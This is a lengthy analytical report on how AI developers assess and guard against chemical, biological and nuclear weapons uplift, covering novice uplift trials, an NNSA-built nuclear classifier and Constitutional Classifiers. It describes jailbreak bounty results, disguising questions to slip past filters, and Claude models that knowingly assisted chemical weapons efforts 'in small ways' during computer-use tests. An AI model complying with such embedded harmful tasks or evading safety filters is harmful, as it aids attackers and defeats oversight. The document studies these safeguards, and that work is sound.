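Sim reported that Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher who co-presents the BBC programme *AI Decoded*, asked whether it can ever be safe for AI systems to handle sensitive information about chemicals, explosives and dirty bombs. Hare said that no treaty or other regulation covers the companies' work in this area, and added, "All of this is happening out of sight."

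Hare may have meant that experts will teach a model about weapons while trying to make it safe. The Jerusalem Post mentioned warnings that efforts to harden models could expose them to more weapons data during training and evaluation. The concern about evaluation is mostly mistaken, because a model learns during training and answering a test question afterwards does not change it. The tester needs the correct answer to mark the model's reply, but does not have to show it to the model. Training carries more risk, and OpenAI's policy manager would draw up categories of risk that inform training data. But a company can teach a model to refuse by pairing dangerous requests with refusals, without including dangerous answers. It also has to keep the test transcripts out of later training data.

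Silicon Canals raised a similar objection, that testing brings weapons knowledge into a company's systems, but conceded that a model trained on public chemistry literature may already contain enough knowledge to be dangerous. In that case, a company without experts would have nobody able to recognise the dangerous knowledge already in its model. Experts can also help keep such knowledge out of a model by identifying documents to remove before training. Anthropic reported in 2025 that this kind of filtering had cut a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about CBRN weapons by about a third while preserving its harmless abilities. But much of the material is dual use, so a stricter filter would also remove information that toxicologists and vaccine researchers need. A model that can search the web may still retrieve information that was removed from its training data.

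A leak of test material is a more serious danger. An expert who writes a threat model or an answer key has to record which methods would work. That document could be more useful to an attacker than the public sources behind it, because the expert has already separated the correct information from the errors.

Companies can reduce this danger by writing down as little as possible, restricting who can read it, avoiding secret information, and testing models on harmless tasks that need similar skills. Anthropic later advertised for a conventional weapons specialist who could analyse weapons "using only open sources", but an expert's selection from those sources would still be useful to a thief. The best defence of the practice is that a thief has to break in to get an answer key, whereas anyone with an account can question an untested model. That seems right if the company guards the documents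 well, but none of the advertisements describes how it would do this.

Hare's remark about work happening out of sight also raises the question of whether private companies should hold this expertise. Silicon Canals argued that high salaries draw specialists away from public bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, and leave governments less able to regulate the companies. Axios likewise said talent was flocking to the private sector instead of government. Neither gave figures. Although only a small number of posts were advertised, few people are qualified for them, and losing two or three specialists might weaken a public laboratory.

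Companies reasonably reply that they need people who understand the danger because they build the models and decide when to release them. A government laboratory could not easily test every version from outside. Governments can also help a company with its tests without sharing secret knowledge, as the US government has done with Anthropic on nuclear risks. None of this provides an independent check on the company's conclusions. Hare's claim that there is no regulation goes slightly too far, since OpenAI restricted its post because of export controls, but those controls limit who may see technical data and do not require anyone to inspect a company's tests.

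### Supplying the military

Some critics see a contradiction in companies that try to keep weapons from the public while selling AI to the armed forces. Silicon Canals argued that Anthropic's search for a weapons expert supports its reputation for safety, while military work through Palantir, a data analysis company, brings in revenue. According to The Jerusalem Post, US security agencies had used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and Claude was among the systems used in the attack on Iran.

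Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department tests whether the company will keep its usage limits when they cost it money. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February 2026 the department's head, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

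Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August, a federal judge in California found one of them unlawful. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the judge considered it retaliation. A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the decision as a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

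OpenAI reached an agreement with the department. Cyber Daily reported that OpenAI's terms also exclude mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and that the company claimed the agreement had stronger guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's.

Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that its two restrictions were more than branding, since it could have kept the military's business by dropping them. People who object to all military work can still object, because Anthropic wanted to continue that work on its own terms. The dispute was not about CBRN weapons. A company can consistently keep information about nerve agents from the public while helping an army analyse intelligence, especially when the army's government has renounced chemical weapons. Explosives are a harder case, because armies use them lawfully, and the policy manager might have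 to forbid the public from asking questions that a defence contractor asks every day.

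## Experiments on whether AI helps people make weapons

Anthropic's weapons risk jobs are based on the belief that an AI model could help someone make a weapon they could not otherwise have made. Researchers have tested this in controlled experiments since at least 2023. AI has helped novices a great deal with answering questions and making plans, but much less with laboratory work.

### Amodei's argument and the replies to it

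Dario Amodei explained the reasoning behind that belief in a January 2026 essay, which the press later cited when covering the July jobs. Fortune (2026) pointed out that he had already talked for years about AI helping people develop biological or chemical weapons.

Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. There are exceptions, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But Amodei thinks making or obtaining a contagious agent was beyond even Aum's abilities.

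AI could give the ability to make these weapons to people who live differently from those who usually have it. Amodei worries less about a model reciting facts than about one coaching an average person through a process that takes weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. He writes that by mid-2025 models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas.

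Sceptics reply that information was never the main obstacle. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge that people learn by practice and seldom write down, such as how to tell by eye that a reaction is ready for the next step. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and enough organisation to keep a project going in secret. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 influenza virus. He supports compulsory screening of such orders as an addition to safeguards on AI.

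Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who gain the ability may still not use it. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and might take more patience than most disturbed people have. But he calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and committed terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, will work towards an attack for a long time. An experiment with volunteers can test whether AI supplies the missing skill, but not whether people would use that skill in an attack.

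### Three sets of experiments

A typical uplift experiment gives one group an AI model and the internet, gives another only the internet, and compares their results. Anthropic has run such trials on planning a biological attack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology tasks done at a computer. Most of the researchers on the second study work at Scale AI, which tests AI models, or SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

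| | Anthropic's planning trials | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Perform the main steps of making a virus, using one common in gene therapy | Answer hard biology questions and complete coding tasks |
| **Time allowed** | Up to two days | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
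| **AI models** | Claude without safeguards, one model per trial | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and others |
| **Result with AI** | Average score of 63% with Opus 4, 42% with Sonnet 4 | 5.2% finished the core tasks | Just over 17% of answers correct |
| **Result with internet only** | Average score of 25% | 6.6% finished the core tasks | About 5% of answers correct |

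### Planning an attack on paper

The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans in Anthropic's trials against a detailed list of the steps an attacker would need. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, slightly below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as the threshold for requiring its ASL-3 protections.

However, the margin of error was too wide to show whether Opus 4 was below the threshold. The internet-only group scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 70%, and Anthropic gives the Opus 4 score as 63% plus or minus 13 points, a range of 50% to 76%. The top of Sonnet 4's range was 53%, well below the threshold. This fits Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4. The trials may also have been very small, since Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

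Every participant who used Opus 4 made at least one critical mistake, one that would make the plan fail, so a score of 63% does not mean that a plan had a 63% chance of working. If Amodei had this trial in mind when he wrote about doubling or tripling the likelihood of success, he was treating a ratio of scores as a ratio of probabilities. But participants had only two days, and a real attacker could spend months finding and correcting mistakes. The Opus 4 group also made far fewer critical mistakes than the internet-only group.

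A similar experiment in 2023 found no significant difference between plans made with AI and plans made with the internet alone. Anthropic attributes the change to better models. Safeguards may also explain part of it, because the 2023 participants used ordinary public models, which sometimes refused to help.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Anthropic ran its first laboratory experiment in 2024, with eight people carrying out basic biology procedures. The company saw no uplift from AI, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. It took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people thought. Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that became one of the two funders of Active Site's work.

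Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and 76 to use only the internet. Staff taught participants safety but not biology, and gave them goals without instructions. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

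The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people finished all three with AI and five without it. So few people succeeded that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by about three-quarters. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed with the internet and 40% with AI. They calculate that, at the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant effect if AI doubled the odds of success.

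Partial progress is more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

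AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but between the second and eighth weeks they became less convinced that the models were helping. Over the same period, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The trial only partly supports the sceptics who stress hands-on skill. Cell culture depends on clean technique and a practised eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder. Participants had to work out which fragments and chemicals to use, and the models often gave them wrong sequences, so at least part of the difficulty was bad information, which a better model could correct.

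The trial did little to test the other two obstacles, materials and organisation, because Active Site gave the participants a fully equipped laboratory and everything else they needed, and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project alone.

### Biology at a computer

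Zhang and colleagues studied two groups. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each to work with or without AI, usually on a single long task.

AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large increase of roughly three and a half times. The headline figure, "4.16× more accurate", is higher because it is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer with and without AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions for specialists, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22.2%.

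Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices may have had longer. Most of the written results also come from the same ten people, and a few of them found some questions from two public tests online.

AI brought no measurable benefit on one of the eight tests, a long virology task on which novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for this test, so the result suggests that much of AI's benefit on the other tests came from helping novices find the right information. However, the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this test.

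The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. Some participants evidently had a correct answer available and did not use it. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so uplift could grow simply because people learn to use AI better.

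They also report that 89.6% of AI users gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because someone who mentions no difficulty may never have asked for anything that a model would refuse, and a test question about virology is much less alarming than a request for an attack plan. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic protected with real-time classifiers.

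### Why results on paper and at the bench differ

The laboratory and computer studies used many of the same models, so differences between the models explain little of the gap in results. According to a co-author's account of the laboratory trial, published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities by early 2025. But nobody knew whether that would let a novice do the laboratory work.

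A test question describes the problem, usually in an expert's words, but a novice in a laboratory first has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it well enough to get useful advice. Photographs would help, but 40% of the AI users in the laboratory trial never uploaded one. Novices also struggle to recognise a bad answer, and following one can waste a week of laboratory work. In the computer study, people who used AI and said they were 100% sure were right only about 45% of the time.

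Laboratory steps also depend on one another. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and a novice gets each one right 80% of the time with no chance to repeat it. The novice would score 80% in a test of the separate steps but complete the whole procedure only 11% of the time. If AI raised the success rate at each step to 90%, the novice would complete it 35% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real experimenters can try again, but the example shows that even if a model gives little help in laboratory experiments, a slightly better one could give much more.

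Even a large gain in laboratory skill might not raise the danger in proportion. Before the results came out, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish the core tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also considered a future trial that found a fivefold uplift, and associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They may also have overestimated that increase, but they evidently expected obstacles other than skill to remain.

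### What newer models can do

Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and the results appeared six months later. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 48.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' 22.1%. It also beat the human baseline on four tests of practical biology, including DNA sequences and DNA assembly. Claude Sonnet 4, which Active Site's participants could use, fell below the baseline on all four. AI had not helped the trial's participants enough with these skills, so a repeat with current models could turn out differently.

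OpenAI's 2026 results are less uniform. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, while experts scored 54%. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 exceeded the human baseline on a test of the same name, but the two companies may have used different versions of it.

Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial with Opus 4.6. It already applies ASL-3 protections to any model at least as capable as Opus 4, so it reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need those protections. This is a reasonable way to choose protections, but it leaves no comparable measure of how much uplift has grown since Opus 4. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot easily infer from test scores how much a model would help a real attacker over several months, and that experts disagree about how important tacit knowledge is.

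Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, with people who had more training. PhD-level biologists with AI earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the results, adds that virology protocols written with Mythos Preview still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures. In another trial, participants planned a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *CB Threat Models*, a companion summary, no plan both relied heavily on the model's help and was realistic enough to carry out. Mythos Preview tended to overcomplicate plans and was poor at telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones.

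In February 2026, Anthropic thought that Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced teams uplift in making new weapons. In the system card (a report on pre-release tests) for its June models, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model was below the higher of its two weapons thresholds, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

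In September, Anthropic again concluded, this time for Mythos 5.1, that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, though it expressed some uncertainty about the higher one. Its most recent automated test for new weapons, which involved designing RNA sequences, appears to date from May. The test's age is a problem because a model can improve in ways that the test does not measure.

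Anthropic released another pair of models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable is the public version, with strong biological safeguards, and Mythos is for vetted organisations. Before release, the model had designed three working electronic devices from scratch. This suggests that designs from current models can work in the physical world, although electronics differs from biology.

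### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Almost all of this evidence concerns biology. Anthropic's February 2026 report gives results from five kinds of test under the heading of chemical and biological weapons, and all five were about biology. The Mythos Preview system card discusses how chemical risks are evaluated, but its detailed results are for biological ones. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 has a high level of chemistry knowledge, but the biology trials show that a model's knowledge is a poor predictor of what a novice can do with it.

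The biology results may not carry over to chemistry. Chemists do not have to keep cells alive for weeks, but they may have to handle substances that could kill them. Aum Shinrikyo, a skilled and organised group, made the nerve agent for its attack long before modern AI existed, so AI could probably help people with less training the most. A controlled study could test this with harmless reactions that need similar skills, as Active Site did with a gene therapy virus.

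An uplift ratio would be even harder to interpret for nuclear and radiological weapons, because access to material is the main obstacle. AI might double the quality of a novice's plan without bringing the novice much closer to a weapon. Public research is also difficult because governments classify many of the correct answers.

### Willingness to help

Uplift trials measure how much a model can help when it has few or no restrictions, not whether it would agree to help in ordinary use. Anthropic reported a worrying result on the second question in February 2026. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some tests of computer use, in which a model operates software instead of only replying in a chat. In some cases the models knowingly supported "in small ways" efforts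 to develop chemical weapons or commit other serious crimes.

A model can comply with a harmful request without giving the user much help. For example, it might identify a spreadsheet as a list of ingredients for a chemical weapon and tidy the columns anyway. It has failed to refuse, but the user could easily have done the same job. A model that refuses every such request may still contain extensive information about chemical weapons, which a successful jailbreak could make available. The danger is greatest when a model contains such information and can be made to provide it.

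Axios also reported that Anthropic considered the risk low but not negligible. That rating was for sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes largely on its own initiative, not for the chance that someone would make a chemical weapon with Claude's help. Anthropic had only recently developed the tests, so they may have exposed a weakness that older models shared.

One possible explanation is that Claude learned to refuse mainly in conversations, where users state their requests directly. In computer use, the harmful purpose may appear in a file halfway through a long, otherwise ordinary task. This weakness could matter more as people give AI longer projects. A single clerical task provides almost no uplift, but a model that completed hundreds of them could do much of the organising that a lone attacker would otherwise have to do.

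## The nuclear filter built with the US government

A company can hire a virologist to check Claude's answers about viruses. Answers about nuclear weapons are harder to check because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret. In April 2024, Anthropic therefore began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In August 2025, Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

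### Testing for secrets

The basic physics of nuclear weapons is public, and much of it also applies to power reactors. The secrets are mostly in the engineering. An Anthropic employee without a security clearance who reads a detailed answer about weapon design may be unable to tell whether it is correct, copied from an inaccurate website or made up. A correct answer key could itself be secret, because the US Atomic Energy Act treats information about weapon design as secret unless the government has released it, even if the person who worked it out never saw a classified document.

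An outsider may also miss the questions that matter. A request for a material's properties could look like routine engineering to a physicist but worry someone who knows how weapons designers use that material.

NNSA staff have the necessary knowledge and access to computers approved for classified work. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), they first red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, and a pilot programme running until February 2025 let them also test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time one of the most advanced AI models had been used in one. Anthropic did not disclose what they found.

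### From a secret list to a filter

After a year of this testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that a conversation concerns weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. It could do so because a suspicious subject can be listed without revealing the secret that makes it suspicious.

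Anthropic's policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. The NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. The NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether each score matched the correct label. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

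Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons in this test and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly, hence the "96% accuracy" in the headlines.

These three figures show roughly what was in the test set. The classifier made no mistakes on harmless prompts, so the 3.8% of all prompts it got wrong were dangerous ones it missed. It missed 5.2% of the dangerous prompts, so dangerous prompts made up about 73% of the set (3.8 divided by 5.2). A set of 300 would have contained about 219 dangerous prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and 81 harmless ones.

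The 81 harmless prompts are too few to support Anthropic's statement that the result suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of 81. The detection rate is more reliable, with a margin of error from about 91% to 97%. Both results would be less impressive if Anthropic had kept using the same prompts while it adjusted the classifier, which its account does not rule out.

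The classifier scores conversations without any information about the person, although Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described it as able to tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic did not explain exactly how it turned the NNSA's list into a classifier. It has published much more about its main CBRN filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is the written rules for what a filter should block and allow.

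In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used these rules to produce synthetic training data. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each forbidden and permitted category. Rules on nuclear technology might allow an explanation of how a reactor generates electricity but forbid help with making material for a bomb. The model would then write many versions of both kinds of request. The researchers also altered examples to add variety and included many ordinary, harmless conversations so that the filter would not learn to react to every mention of uranium.

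This method is convenient for training a weapons filter because nobody has to collect real conversations with people who are building weapons. However, the filter is trained on situations that the rule-writers imagined or the language model generated, and real users do things that those situations don't cover.

The first version was expensive, but in Anthropic's automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It had two filters, one for the user's request and one for Claude's answer. The second filter did not have access to the request, so it could classify a harmful answer in disguised language as harmless.

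In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single filter that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. They paid people to try to get answers to eight CBRN questions past each version. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old version and two in 226,000 on the new one, so the rate fell by about half. With so few weaknesses, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The new filter cost about 50% more to run.

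The researchers reduced the compute needed by filtering in two stages. A filter that uses little compute checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a better filter. The first filter can be wrong often because it does not block anything itself. In one version, it passed on about 10% of the traffic.

In the final version, the first stage is a "probe", which reuses calculations that Claude already does while writing an answer. The probe multiplies the model's internal values by weights learned in training, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability that the conversation is harmful. During training, the researchers average the scores over a run of words or word fragments, so that one alarming word is not enough to flag a whole answer. The second stage combines the probe with a separate language model.

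| | First version (2025) | Version of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused or flagged in real traffic** | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| **Extra computing cost** | 23.7% | About 1% |
| **Resistance to attack** | 4.4% of jailbreaks succeeded in automated tests | In over 1,700 hours, no attack got fully detailed answers to all eight questions |

The 0.05% figure comes from a trial in which the filter scored real conversations without blocking any. The results on resistance to attack are not directly comparable, because the tests were different. They also do not show that the filter is unbeatable. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, although this took considerable effort.

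A jailbreak can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two ways of disguising questions from a difficult science test, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker may therefore get past a filter but receive a worse answer. The large gap between the two methods worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a third that reduces performance even less.

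### Why filters still need analysts

When Anthropic ran the nuclear classifier on real conversations, it wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing the news. Events in the Middle East, presumably the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, had led many people to ask Claude about nuclear weapons. Anthropic corrected the false alarms with a second tool, which summarises many flagged conversations together. A question about enrichment that may look suspicious by itself is easy to explain when many people ask similar questions in the week of an air strike.

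False alarms are hard to avoid because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 out of 10 million conversations with an AI model are dangerous. A filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A second check keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Illustrative numbers | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **All conversations** | 10 | 9,999,990 |
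| **After the filter** | 9.5 | About 10,000 |
| **After the second check** | About 9 | About 100 |

After the first stage, only about one flag in 1,000 is correct, even though the filter rarely makes a mistake on a single conversation. After the second check, about one in 12 is correct. If the company banned everyone still on the list, it would ban about 100 innocent people along with the nine dangerous ones, so it needs someone to read the remaining 109 conversations. An analyst could do that in a few days, while reading 10,000 would take months. The radiological and nuclear analyst that Anthropic advertised for in July 2026 would make these kinds of decisions.

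The example also shows why "96% accuracy" is uninformative. A filter that never flagged anything would be wrong about only 10 of the 10 million conversations, so it would be 99.9999% accurate but useless. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts in Anthropic's test were dangerous, so almost any flag was likely to be right. The false-alarm rate matters far more in real traffic, and the test provides the least information about it.

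A company could reduce false alarms by making the filter less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the 10 dangerous conversations. The right sensitivity depends on what happens after a flag. A false alarm that only blocks an answer annoys a student, but the company needs to be much surer if a flag can lead to a ban or a report to the government. A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Anthropic's summaries made different mistakes from the classifier because they included other conversations, which the classifier had not used.

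Analysts cannot review conversations that the filter does not check. In August 2025 Anthropic described the nuclear classifier as an experimental addition that monitored "a percentage of Claude traffic". If that percentage had been 10%, the classifier would on average have checked one of the 10 dangerous conversations in the example. Anthropic has since had a serious gap of this kind in its biology filters, which did not cover contractors' traffic for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

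Anthropic's best evidence that the nuclear classifier catches real threats comes from routine tests by its own red-teamers. They sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts without knowing about the classifier, and it flagged the prompts. This test was fairer than the synthetic one because nobody had written the prompts with the classifier in mind. But a red-teamer trying to provoke Claude may be much easier to spot than a patient attacker trying to look ordinary.

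### After the dispute with the Pentagon

The partnership depended on good relations between Anthropic and the US government, and these broke down six months after the announcement. PBS reported that on 27 February 2026 President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, although Anthropic's dispute was with the Defense Department and the NNSA is part of the Energy Department.

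The Energy Department had extensive use of Claude to wind down. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people and designs nuclear weapons. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quoted an NNSA spokesperson saying the department was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and all its uses of the company's technology. Salem also cited a Washington Post report that the dispute came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States.

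Trump's order did not necessarily affect the classifier, because Anthropic runs it on its own systems and already had the list of indicators. The greater risk was to later work. New models may contain information that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not, and Anthropic would struggle to find out without cleared testers. The list could also become outdated as people learn to phrase their questions differently.

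The appeals court's decision in September lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision does not directly cover the Energy Department, so the matter remains unsettled for the NNSA. However, the majority's reasoning could worry any security agency. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national security functions.

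Relations with civilian agencies seem to have improved by the autumn. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page lists an 8 October commitment of $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research and involves the Energy Department. On 27 October Anthropic announced a 40% discount on Claude for government customers. In an undated statement about the Genesis Mission, Anthropic includes the nuclear classifier among its "past projects" with the department. That could simply mean the joint development is finished.

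It is unclear whether NNSA staff still test new versions of Claude, or whether the classifier now covers all traffic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives detailed results for chemical and biological weapons but has no section on nuclear ones. Testing may have continued, since secret results would not appear there. Anthropic was still recruiting for nuclear work in July, five months after Trump's order, so it evidently remained interested in the subject.

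### Criticism of the partnership

Some critics doubt that the danger is realistic. WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* points out that the original nuclear science is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without help from a chatbot. Anthropic largely agrees that getting nuclear material is the main obstacle to building one.

North Korea is a weaker example than it first appears, because a government that already has nuclear material may still lack knowledge. North Korea's first test, in 2006, produced a much smaller explosion than expected. Good advice might have saved it time, and could save another country time now. But a government could also use a model from a company without such a classifier, or run one whose weights are free to download. Anthropic's classifier therefore does little against such a government unless other developers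 have something similar.

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the laboratory trial of AI assistance. The Forum now has an *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, but it releases material from it only after careful expert review, because it is concerned about information hazards (facts that would help an attacker) and attention hazards (publications that draw attention to a promising method). As a result, outsiders cannot easily tell whether other companies have adopted the filter.

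Even if the danger is small, the filter may be worth having because it costs so little. Anthropic's newest general filters add about 1% to computing costs, and a nuclear classifier that covers one narrow subject should not need to be expensive. The stronger version of the criticism is that working on nuclear conversations leaves scarce specialist staff less time for biological conversations, where Anthropic itself thinks AI could do more harm.

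A more serious objection is that secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the filter works. The NNSA wrote the indicators, supplied the example prompts and checked the labels. A high score therefore shows that the classifier learned the agency's list, and the score would be just as high if the list left out an important route to a weapon. The published results also don't show how the red-teaming influenced the list. If Claude 3 Sonnet knew little about weapons, even a year of questioning it would not have shown the testers how a more capable model might help someone build one.

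Publishing the list would be a poor solution because it would tell attackers which questions to avoid and, worse, which subjects the US government considers important. The NNSA's involvement provides more outside scrutiny than Anthropic's filters would get if the company wrote and marked every test alone. The agency has a strong interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and no obvious reason to approve a filter it knows is bad. But it helped build the classifier it was checking, so its approval is not an independent review.

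Confidential testing by other government bodies would be a better check. Anthropic has let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute attack some of its classifiers. They found several weaknesses, including one that let an attacker avoid detection entirely, and Anthropic fixed it. This suggests that a developer's own tests are not enough. It is unclear whether either body has examined the nuclear classifier, and the UK institute would presumably need US permission to see the indicators.

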